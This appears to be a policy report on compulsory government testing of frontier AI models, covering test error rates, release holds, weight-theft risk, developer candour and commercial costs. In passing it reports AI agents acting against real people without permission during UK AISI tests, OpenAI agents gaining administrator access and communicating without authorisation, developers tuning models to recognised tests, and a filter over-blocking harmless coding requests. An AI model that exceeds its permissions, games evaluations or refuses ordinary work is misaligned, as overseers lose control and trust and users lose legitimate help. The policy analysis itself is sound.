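| Case | Models flagged | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 5.2 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Better test: catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 49% |
| Lower pass mark for danger: catches 90%, wrongly flags 25% | 11.3 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 16% |
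| Eight dangerous models instead of two | 8.8 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 64% |
| Original test, then a second independent test of flagged models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 72% |

If the government held every flagged model for 30 days, it would delay 3.8 safe models and give testers and developers a month to examine and repair 1.4 dangerous ones. That is about 2.7 safe models for each dangerous one, so the hold is worthwhile if delaying a dangerous model prevents more than about 2.7 times as much harm as delaying a safe one causes. A month's delay could easily meet that standard when the danger is a serious cyberattack or an epidemic, provided testers and developers use the time.

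Permanent refusal would keep those 3.8 safe models off the market. The loss keeps growing, while the benefit may shrink as attackers get similar models elsewhere. UK AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Refusing a closed model because of its hacking ability might therefore protect people for less than a year, unless the model was far ahead of all others.

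A second test would make refusal easier to defend, since 72% of the models that failed both would be dangerous. But it would clear some dangerous models that the first test had caught, raising the average number missed from 0.6 to 1.0. The improvement depends on the tests being independent, and two teams that ask similar questions with the same budget will tend to make the same mistakes.

If the possible disaster is bad enough, even a 27% chance of danger is a good reason to keep a model off the market. Instead of issuing a final refusal, officials could impose a temporary hold that they can renew only with new evidence. They could allow the model's release if a later test cleared it or the developer fixed the problem. A hold is better than a refusal whenever more testing could change the answer. But if renewal didn't require new evidence, an agency could block the model indefinitely without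 ever formally refusing it.

The example makes officials' job easier in one way, because real officials wouldn't know their error rates. If a test caught both dangerous models in its first year, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would still run from about 16% to 100%. Researchers could learn more by training models to have a hidden dangerous skill and asking testers to find it, though planted skills may be easier to find than real ones.

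### Does competence follow authority and money?

Supporters of compulsory testing can reply that CAISI is weak because Congress and the White House have kept it weak. Experts might be more willing to take a pay cut to work there if developers had to listen to them. In American drug regulation, too, the legal power partly came before the capacity to use it. In 1962, Congress required drug makers to prove that their products worked, although the Food and Drug Administration could not by itself review the thousands of drugs already on sale. Waiting until the agency was ready might have delayed the requirement for a long time. In 1966, the agency brought in the National Academy of Sciences to help with the review.

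Britain's experience supports the part of this reply about money. Within three years of its founding, UK AISI was running some of the best public tests of frontier models. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, although CAISI may have unpublished findings. But UK AISI did this without any power to compel access or stop a release, so a government can evidently build a competent testing office first and decide later whether to give it more power.

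The American experience in 2026 is a warning against holding back models before hiring the experts needed to do it well. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that officials had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of those experts before they began. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes him calling the result an "almost vibes-based system". Khan was criticizing an administration of the other party, but the shortage he described was real. That June, the national cyber director's head of policy was preparing to leave, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described his departure as a further loss of technical expertise.

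Congress could also grant the power without providing the money to use it. Obernolte tried to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million in committee but withdrew the amendment, and Transformer reports that a House budget ceiling stood in the way. Money also doesn't remove every problem. Even at UK AISI, agents being tested in July acted against real people and organisations without permission, according to its *Incident Report*.

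Congress could begin by requiring access to models before release and funding the testing properly, then allow short delays for dangers that testers can measure reasonably well. These delays would probably cover software attacks before biological weapons, because a tester can watch a model break into a simulated network but cannot safely watch a novice grow a virus. Congress could wait to add a power to block releases permanently until outside scientists had checked the tests' error rates.

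The objection to withholding all formal power until the testers are ready is that presidents may act anyway. The government restricted Fable 5 with no agreed test, and withholding formal power wouldn't by itself stop officials from doing the same again. A law allowing a short delay, with a deadline and written reasons, would at least require them to show what their testers had found.

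## Would compelled access make theft of model weights more likely?

An office that tests unreleased models is an obvious target for anyone who wants to steal one. How much a thief could get depends mainly on where the weights are during the test, and only indirectly on whether the law requires the test. Congress could require testing but forbid officials to copy anything, or it could leave testing voluntary while developers send weights to government laboratories, as has already happened. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to run one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

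### What an intruder could take

The table assumes that a hacker has broken into the testing office's computers.

| How officials test the model | What the hacker could take | Can the developer limit the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions through an interface, safeguards on | Test questions and results, and a login to the unreleased model | Yes, by cancelling the login |
| Questions through an interface, safeguards off | The same, plus direct help with cyberattacks or weapons | Yes, except for answers the hacker already has |
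| An interface that also shows activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer | The same, plus clues to how the developer built the model | Only for future use |
| Work at the developer's own machines | The notes and results that testers bring back | The model was never in the office |
| A copy of the weights | The whole model | No |

Logins to AI models sometimes leak. In July 2025 an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency accidentally published a key that let anyone send questions to dozens of xAI's models. A developer can cancel a key like that within minutes of hearing about it. A leaked key to a version without safeguards would be more dangerous, because a hacker could use it to collect a lot of working attack code in one weekend.

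Access to a model's internals reveals more than its answers alone. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the probabilities that the company's public interface returned. One layer is a small part of a model, and OpenAI then restricted the interface. But government testers would often get more detailed data than the public does, and a hacker who stole months of that data could learn things a rival company would pay for.

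Officials who need white-box access don't necessarily need a copy of the weights. A developer can let testers read activations, or even train the model further, on servers that it controls.

### Which proposals would let officials keep a copy

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would let the energy secretary request a model's weights, is the clearest case of compelled access that could make theft more likely. The testing would be classified, but the U.S. Senate text has no rules on where the Energy Department would store the weights, who could use them or when it must delete them. The bill also encourages assessments by outside parties, so contractors might receive copies. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill has no rules for any weights the department still held then.

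*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, praises the bill for making developers disclose "essentially all information" about their systems. It suggests improvements, such as disclosure before training, but doesn't discuss how the department would keep the information safe. The omission is surprising because MIRI's researchers think the technology could kill everyone, and a thief who got the weights from the department could run the model without any oversight.

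The June executive order makes access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements", but it does not specify whether officials get a login or a copy of the model. The unpublished August framework may settle this. The American AI Security Act would leave the question to regulations.

European law includes more safeguards. The Commission can ask for access through an interface or by other technical means, but under Article 78 of the EU AI Act officials may request only the data they strictly need. They must protect it and delete it once they no longer need it.

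Anthropic's framework would forbid independent evaluators from copying or keeping confidential information. Anyone with access to a version of a model without safeguards would need security that matched the harm a thief could do with it. Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluators' work, and the ban on copying ought to apply to that agency too. But the framework would also create another target for hackers, because developers would have to give the agency detailed documents about their security on request. A hacker who stole those documents would know which defences to expect at every large developer.

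### The record of government and industry

Hackers have stolen very sensitive records from American agencies. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. Officials blamed China. The hackers had used a contractor's login, and a government office that tests AI models is also likely to hire contractors if it is short of experts.

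In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The agencies included the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and the Energy Department, which would hold the weights under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The Energy Department said the malicious code had reached only its business networks. The companies included Microsoft, and the hackers viewed some of its source code.

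These were mostly attacks on ordinary office systems. In Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), former officials and security experts worry that such systems are old and that attackers could get in through contractors. The classified networks that the NSA uses are much harder to enter, but the NSA has lost dangerous material too. Starting in 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the agency. Other hackers built one of these into WannaCry, a program that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. This loss is probably the closest precedent for a stolen model, because it gave criminals a capability that the government had kept for itself.

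Developers have a mixed security record as well. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit China. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to a research cluster at the company. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says some researchers still keep model weights on their laptops, though he expects this to become rarer.

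The usual standard for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, which defines five security levels. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop criminal gangs and many insiders, and one at level 5 could withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods of attack in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 5 is still a research project, and multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force that is building prototypes in the hope of turning it into a standard that companies can adopt.

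The RAND report recommends keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. Sending a copy to the government puts the weights on more systems and gives more people access.

### How much risk a second copy adds

Giving the government a copy of a model's weights gives thieves a second target, because the company keeps its own copy. This is true even if the government's copy is in a classified facility, which supporters of government testing can reply is safer than an AI company, and may well be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 10% chance of losing a model's weights to theft in a year, and a classified site has a 2% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that somebody steals the model from at least one of them is about 12%. If the government kept its copy in an ordinary office that was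 no safer than the developer, the chance would be 19%.

The risk would fall only if the government also helped the developer protect its own copy. If advice from the NSA cut the developer's risk from 10% to 7%, the total would be about 9%, slightly lower than the 10% without government involvement. Gottheimer and three colleagues proposed similar help in June 2025, in a bill that would have the NSA write a security playbook for AI, according to *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025). But the playbook would not depend on compulsory testing, so it is a weak argument for sending anyone the weights.

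Keeping several developers' models at one government site would raise the risk of losing them all more than it would raise the average number stolen. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of a model theft per year, the chance that all five have a model stolen in the same year is one in 100,000. If a government site also holds all five models, and has a 2% chance per year of a break-in that exposes all of them, that chance rises to at least one in 50. An intelligence service would also know where to find all five models.

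Unreleased models make the site that holds them more attractive to thieves. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the main danger to American interests is the theft of models that companies use internally and the public has never seen. A law that gave the government access during training would expose more of these models to theft. If a developer plans to publish its weights anyway, defenders would lose a few weeks at most from an early theft.

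A developer's secrets can be stolen without its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that RAND published in July 2026, lists 44 ways to steal the methods and know-how that make models better. It notes that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough. A ban on copying therefore gives little protection against a tester who later joins a rival. The paper emphasises compartmentalisation as a remedy, which means that each person learns only what the job requires. Testers who checked a model for biological risks would then learn nothing about how the developer had trained it.

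### When several governments want the same model

If Washington can demand a copy of the weights, other governments can ask for one too as a condition of entering their markets. In the example above, where the developer and a classified site hold copies, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 12%. If four allied governments also held copies, each with a 5% chance of losing its copy in a year, that would rise to about 28%. It would also be harder for a developer to inspect the defences of four foreign sites than those of one.

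Developers already expect to deal with several testing offices. Sam Altman told Axios that working closely with safety institutes "in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere in the world" would become more important, CBS News reported in September. Giving logins to many governments works fairly well, because the developer can monitor each login and cancel it.

Ordinary software provides a precedent. Microsoft has let governments inspect its source code since 2003, and it runs centres for this in several countries, including China. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars all three from demanding source code as a condition of sale, but it lets a regulator require a company to make the code available for a specific investigation, with safeguards against disclosure. Congress could write the same distinction into an AI law, which would help American developers refuse a foreign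 government that wanted to keep the weights.

Governments could also share one set of tests. The American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. But Britain's access was interrupted in September 2026, which gives an ally good reason to want testing that doesn't depend on Washington's permission.

### Protections and what testers give up

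Testing on the developer's servers is the strongest protection against theft, partly because weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief could copy that in a little over two hours through a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited all traffic leaving the servers to one megabit per second, which is ample for text, copying would take about three months, during which somebody might notice the theft.

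If the weights stay on a company's computers, officials cannot safely type secret questions into them. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may itself contain classified information. The developer could see the questions, and a later model might learn the answers in training. Officials therefore have to move the weights to where the classified material is kept or bring that material to the developer. One compromise is a government-cleared room at the developer's site, with computers that connect to nothing outside the room.

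Another option is a secure enclave, a computer chip that keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor and runs only approved programs. Officials could hold an encrypted copy they could not read. However, skilled testers constantly change their methods of attack during a test, which they could not do if every new tool needed approval. The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, academics extracted secret keys from several such systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000, though they needed physical access to the machines.

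Deletion rules would limit how long each model could be stolen from the government. If five developers released models at OpenAI's 2026 pace and the NSA kept each one for 30 days, it would hold three or four on an average day. Without deletion, it would hold all 25 released models after seven months. But deletion would prevent testers from going back to an old model when somebody invented a better test. The law could solve this by requiring the developer to preserve each model and provide it again on request.

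Liability works less directly. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets can already go to prison, and Congress could also promise developers compensation for a leak. That promise would give the testing office a reason to avoid holding weights it didn't need, but it might also make cautious managers refuse deep access that their tests required. Compensation would not retrieve the model, and it could be hard to prove whose copy had leaked unless each one carried a hidden mark. When an employee of an early customer leaked a model from the French developer Mistral in January 2024, the company said that copy was watermarked.

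Congress has so far paid more attention to the companies' security than to the testers'. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill from September that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and prevent the theft of weights. They would have to update the report every 90 days and disclose an acute national security risk within 72 hours. A testing law could place similar duties on the government testing office and require it to warn the developer as soon as it suspected a break-in.

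The law could also let officials copy the weights only in exceptional cases. Most cyber tests can run on the developer's servers, so officials would need a copy mainly for tests with classified questions. The law could limit copies to those tests, name the facility that would hold them, and require a senior official to explain in writing why the developer's servers would not be suitable.

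## Would compulsion make developers less candid with testers?

Developers share a good deal with government testers that no law requires. They provide models with the safeguards turned off, describe results they haven't finished checking and have engineers explain how filters work. Opponents of compulsion argue that developers do this because the testers cannot punish them. If a finding could delay a launch, a developer might have lawyers review every answer and share only what the law required.

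If developers became less candid, a law could replace part of what testers would lose by requiring developers to provide the unprotected model, the test logs and the written results. It could also require an engineer to attend a meeting, but it couldn't make the engineer mention a worry that nobody had asked about. The concern about candor therefore applies mainly to informal help. It is also a stronger argument against letting governments delay releases than against compelled access, because developers have less to fear from a tester who cannot delay their model.

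### What goodwill has produced

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) to cooperate with developers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that AISI would not be a regulator or take responsibility for release decisions. It might instead become a "trusted intermediary" for safety information, since competition law and trade secrecy limit what rival companies can tell each other. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) described testing as a young science with almost no agreed standards, and said the institute did not aim to declare any system safe.

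Neither document gives candour as the reason for staying out of regulation, but the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) does. The paper, which drew on people from industry, universities and civil society, came out when ministers were planning to give the office a legal footing. It predicted that becoming a regulator would undermine the trusted position of the office, which was then less than a year old.

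Its work since then gives the prediction some support. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They share such findings with the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American testers deep access to their systems in 2025. OpenAI said it took no more than one business day to fix two new flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. A repair that quick seems unlikely if each flaw were also evidence in a licensing case.

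British ministers still rely on this argument. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan told MPs that Britain had early access to frontier models because of "capability, not statute", and that they should judge any switch to compulsion by whether it kept that access (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). UK AISI's director similarly said that developers share models because they want to know about the dangers (Hersey, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*, 2025).

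### How developers might say less

A government that can delay a release gives the company a reason to hide whatever might cause a delay. Aircraft makers already face regulators with this kind of power. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air-safety regulator, about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. An accurate account could have led the FAA to require expensive simulator training for airline pilots. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over the deception, but only after the crashes.

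Written records are another worry. An engineer's note that a filter "probably won't hold" helps a tester, but a victim's lawyer could demand the same note after an attack. That risk exists under voluntary testing too, though compulsion could make it worse. A 2002 American law protects information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security, and limits its use in civil lawsuits. The law doesn't protect information that the government compels, so a statute compelling testing would need to include its own protection.

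A company can also avoid learning something it would have to report. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes an American bill that would require developers to report certain dangers, including a model's ability to support serious cyberattacks, within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that they exist. A developer that never ran the right test might have nothing to report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises a related concern that developers may examine their own practices less closely if they must publish details of how they govern internal models. Confidential reporting would ease the concern about publicity, but only a duty to run particular tests would stop developers from avoiding those tests.

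Finally, developers can train a model to do well on tests they recognise. AISI keeps its methods confidential to prevent this. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests lasted. Researchers exposed the difference in emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI testers can likewise vary their questions. But a tester whose result can stop a launch has to guard its questions more closely, and a developer that doesn't know what its model got wrong will find it harder to fix.

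### What aviation's immunity programmes found

Aviation has had confidential reporting alongside a powerful regulator for 50 years. In December 1974 TWA flight 514 crashed near Washington, killing 92 people. According to *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, a paper about laboratory accidents, investigators discovered that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident a few weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

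The FAA started a safety reporting programme in 1975 and promised to waive most penalties for people who used it. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an accidental violation, but not for a crime or an accident. The programme now receives more than 100,000 reports a year.

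Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. Until 2001 Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment if they reported their own mistakes, and they filed about 15 reports a year. Parliament then made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year. Because the law introduced the duty and the immunity together, nobody can separate their effects. But the Danish case does show that compulsion need not reduce candour when honest reporters are protected from punishment. American reports of near mid-air collisions also rose when the FAA granted immunity in 1968, and fell after it withdrew the immunity at the end of 1971.

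More reports do not always mean better information. People choose which incidents to send to NASA, and NASA doesn't verify most of them, so nobody can tell from the number of reports how often a problem occurs. Some pilots file mainly to get the waiver.

The comparison with pilots is also weakened by two differences. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but a report about an unreleased frontier model could come from only a few companies, and the details would usually identify which. The FAA can also waive the penalty that pilots mainly fear without leaving a hazard in place. Developers mainly fear a delayed release, and if the government waived the delay for a dangerous flaw, it would defeat the purpose of the test.

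Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived penalties for firms that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This suggests that an active regulator can make companies more candid, provided that they are punished less for disclosing a violation than for being caught. But these firms were disclosing breaches of established rules, whereas an AI developer may be reporting a danger that no rule yet defines.

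### How candid are developers now?

Voluntary sharing has been uneven. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cites reports from 2024 that three of four major developers had not given the British government's AI institute the early access it requested. By 2026 all the main developers were providing some early access, but The New York Times says that the government institute's researchers still don't learn how the top models are trained. Written promises to share can also be noncommittal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for its pledge to share information with governments, because the pledge relied on phrases such as "may" and "aim to".

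The time testers get also varies. Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee that questioned Narayan, complained that the institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 and had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a shortened test. Narayan disputed that the testing was inadequate and offered to send the committee fuller results.

Developers can also disclose incidents late. A team at OpenAI noticed in late May 2026 that agents were communicating without permission. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) dates OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face breach to 21 July, about eight weeks later. Most of the delay occurred because the company failed to recognise what its team had seen, so a penalty for hiding known incidents might not have shortened it much.

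UK AISI was quicker to disclose unauthorised actions by its own test agents. The agents took 19 such actions across 122 test runs from 25 to 28 July, and the findings were public by 6 August, according to eWEEK. AISI had no product launch to protect, which probably made disclosure easier.

Developers may also cooperate partly to avoid a law. The Next Web points out that companies see legislation as the alternative to their agreements with CAISI. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) defend voluntary testing partly by telling developers that it is the best way to keep compulsory testing "off the table". But if the threat of a law produces some of today's candour, a firm promise never to legislate would make developers less candid.

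The June directive was a rough test of the candour argument, because the Commerce Department took two models offline soon after Anthropic had shared them with government testers. Developers kept cooperating. OpenAI let officials review GPT-5.6 later that month, and British testers were working on the latest models in October. This is only weak evidence, because outsiders can see whether a company provides a model but not what its engineers don't tell testers. Ball and Frazier had warned in May that developers might conclude "cooperation invites leakage" if agencies handled their information carelessly. After the directive, developers could just as easily conclude that cooperating could get a model shut down.

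### Separating the tester from the enforcer

The Tony Blair Institute would address this by having one body test models and another enforce the rules. It suggests following the example of the National Data Guardian, a British adviser on the use of health data who issues guidance but cannot punish anyone, while the Information Commissioner's Office can. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. The two proposals could work together if UK AISI kept testing models and the new regulator made the decisions.

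It is difficult to decide how much testers should tell the regulator. Developers will treat a tester that passes on everything as part of the regulator, but if the tester passes on nothing, the regulator will have to decide without its findings. A law could specify in advance that testers must refer a flaw likely to help someone cause mass casualties, but keep an engineer's hunch or a half-finished result confidential. The FRONTIER Act has such a rule for its private assessors, who would refer only an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary.

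The candour objection applies more strongly to the American AI Security Act, because the NSA would both test the model and recommend changes, so anything an engineer told a tester could become a condition of release. Congress could reduce the problem by giving the final decision to another official.

Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a reported Treasury proposal for an independent body to vet AI models, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The new body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which would put some distance between testers and the White House. But FINRA both inspects firms and fines them, so a close copy of it would not separate testing from enforcement.

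### Rewarding disclosure and punishing concealment

A safe harbour protects people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. Most of those proposed for AI would protect outside researchers. The Federation of American Scientists argues that legal threats discourage researchers from looking for flaws, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) specifies that the safe harbours it discusses are for third parties, not AI companies.

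Congress could write a similar rule for developers. A developer that reported a flaw before testers found it might escape fines, and officials could agree not to restart the review period while the developer fixed it. The release would stay on hold if the flaw was serious. The Trump administration's November call to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents was a step in this direction. Waiving fines is easier to defend than waiving liability to victims, who had no say in the agreement.

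Immunity alone won't persuade a company to report a flaw it expects to keep secret. Suppose, for illustration, that reporting the flaw would delay a launch at a cost of $100 million, and that officials have a 10% chance of discovering it if the company hides it. Considering only money, the company gains by reporting only if the fine for concealment is more than $1 billion, whereas California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If a safe harbour shortened the delay and cut its cost to $30 million, a fine above $300 million would be enough.

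Congress could punish developers for concealing a flaw without punishing them for the flaw itself. Knowingly lying to federal officials about something important is already a crime, even in a voluntary programme. Staying silent usually isn't, unless the law requires disclosure. Requiring developers to test their models and disclose serious findings would close that gap.

### Protecting whistleblowers

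Employees can reveal what a company leaves out, if they can speak without losing their jobs. In the example above, if whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 50%, the fine needed to deter concealment would fall from $1 billion to $200 million.

In 2024 journalists revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms.

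SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. It also forbids developers to punish employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about such a danger, but this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a problem while training a model might not qualify, and neither would a contractor. A Senate bill that Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect contractors and a wider group of employees nationwide.

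A testing law could give employees a right to speak to the government's testers without a manager or company lawyer in the room. The law would have to let employees share trade secrets with the testers, since a warning about a model often depends on details of how it works. Some managers might respond by telling fewer people about bad results. But it would be difficult to hide a serious problem from most of the engineers who would have to fix it, and doing so would probably slow the launch.

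## What would compulsory testing cost in innovation and competitive position?

Compulsory testing takes up a developer's staff time and computing power, even if officials can't delay a release. A delay also postpones the developer's sales and its customers' use of the model, and it may send some customers to rivals that don't have to wait. Investors may offer less money if they can't predict how long a delay will last.

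### Staff, computing and a month of sales

The testing itself is cheap for a large company. If 30 engineers and lawyers spent two months preparing a model for government testers and answering their questions, at a full cost of $1 million per person a year, the total would be $5 million. Computing may add little. Ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens each, would cost $25,000 at an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens.

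Safeguards require more resources than testing. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards. It has since promised government testers dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation". No statute required Anthropic to do this, so compulsory testing would account for only part of the expense.

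Waiting can cost far more than testing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August. Suppose a new model would add 20% to that, or $13 billion, spread evenly over its first year. A 30-day hold would defer one twelfth of this, about $1.1 billion, and a 60-day hold one sixth, about $2.2 billion. If the same $13 billion came from sales that grew steadily from zero, a 30-day hold would reduce that year's revenue by about 16%, or $2.1 billion, because the lost month would be the one with the highest sales.

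Deferred revenue isn't necessarily lost. If the model's successor also arrives a month later, the developer gets a full year of sales and loses only what it could have earned on the money during that month. If the successor arrives on its original date, the developer loses a month's sales. It loses more if some customers choose a rival during the hold and stay with it. The table uses the $13 billion assumption, with equal monthly sales and a 10% annual return on money.

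| What happens to sales | Cost of a 30-day hold | Cost of a 60-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| All sales move back by the length of the hold | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| The developer loses the sales it would have made during the hold | $1.1 billion | $2.2 billion |
| The same, and 5% of the rest of the year's sales go to a rival | $1.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| The developer submits the model four weeks early and loses only the extra days' sales | $0.07 billion | $1.1 billion |

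These are revenues, so the developer would lose less in profit. It could use the computers that would have run the new model for research or to serve customers of its older models.

### People who need the model

Most customers can keep using an older model while a release is delayed, so they miss only the new model's improvements. A month without slightly better answers is a small loss for each person, though it adds up across hundreds of millions of people.

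People who defend computer systems may lose more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. If AI accounts for most of that increase of over 1,000, delaying a model like Mythos Preview by a month could leave hundreds of serious flaws undiscovered for that month. The count doesn't show how many of the flaws AI found, and a disclosed flaw still needs to be repaired.

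Attackers can use older open models while a release is delayed. Researchers listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page used GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. This worked for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If a delay kept a better model from Firefox's developers, their job would be harder, while attackers who already had GLM-5.3 could still use it.

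Congress could avoid most of this harm by letting vetted defenders use a model while its public release is delayed. The delay would then help defenders by giving them a head start over attackers.

### What customers lost in June and July

The Fable 5 shutdown mainly hurt customers who had built on the model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, but some businesses' software switched to the newest model automatically. In National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for connections to either model and reroute them. Many customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, which stayed available.

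The damage also lasted beyond the 19 days. Customers who reached Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer than those who bought directly from Anthropic. Anthropic admits that its new filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) warned business customers not to expect a simple return to normal.

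Foreign buyers waited longest for Mythos 5. On 26 June the government partly relaxed the controls, restoring access for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. Legion said in its lawsuit that its business was significantly affected when its Canadian teams lost access. HSF Kramer advised companies to review their contracts and contingency plans in case they suddenly lost access to an American model they depended on.

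Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an estimate of lost sales. On the $13 billion assumption, Anthropic would have lost at most about $680 million in 19 days. The actual loss was probably lower, since customers could use Opus 4.8 and many subscribers pay for a plan that covers several models. OpenAI kept selling its older models during the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6, and selected customers already had the new one. OpenAI accepted the delay but said such a process should not "become the long-term default", according to RANE, a risk-intelligence company.

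Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove thought investors might worry that the government could switch off its models at will. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. A 1% fall would be a loss of $9.7 billion, about nine times the revenue that a 30-day hold would defer. Nobody has shown that the shutdown lowered the valuation, but a possible loss of that size is a reason investors might care more about unpredictable shutdowns than about a delay of known length.

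### A month compared with a developer's lead

Leads at the frontier are short, so even a month's delay can matter. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. A 30-day hold would take up 61% of that time, and a 60-day hold would be longer than all of it.

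That comparison applies to a developer that must wait while its closest rivals don't. If the same hold applies to every developer, each new model comes out a month later but still spends seven weeks at the top. The median also includes models that lost the top spot to a newer model from the same company. Epoch AI's scores show that GPT-5.4 Pro led for exactly seven weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and so kept the lead.

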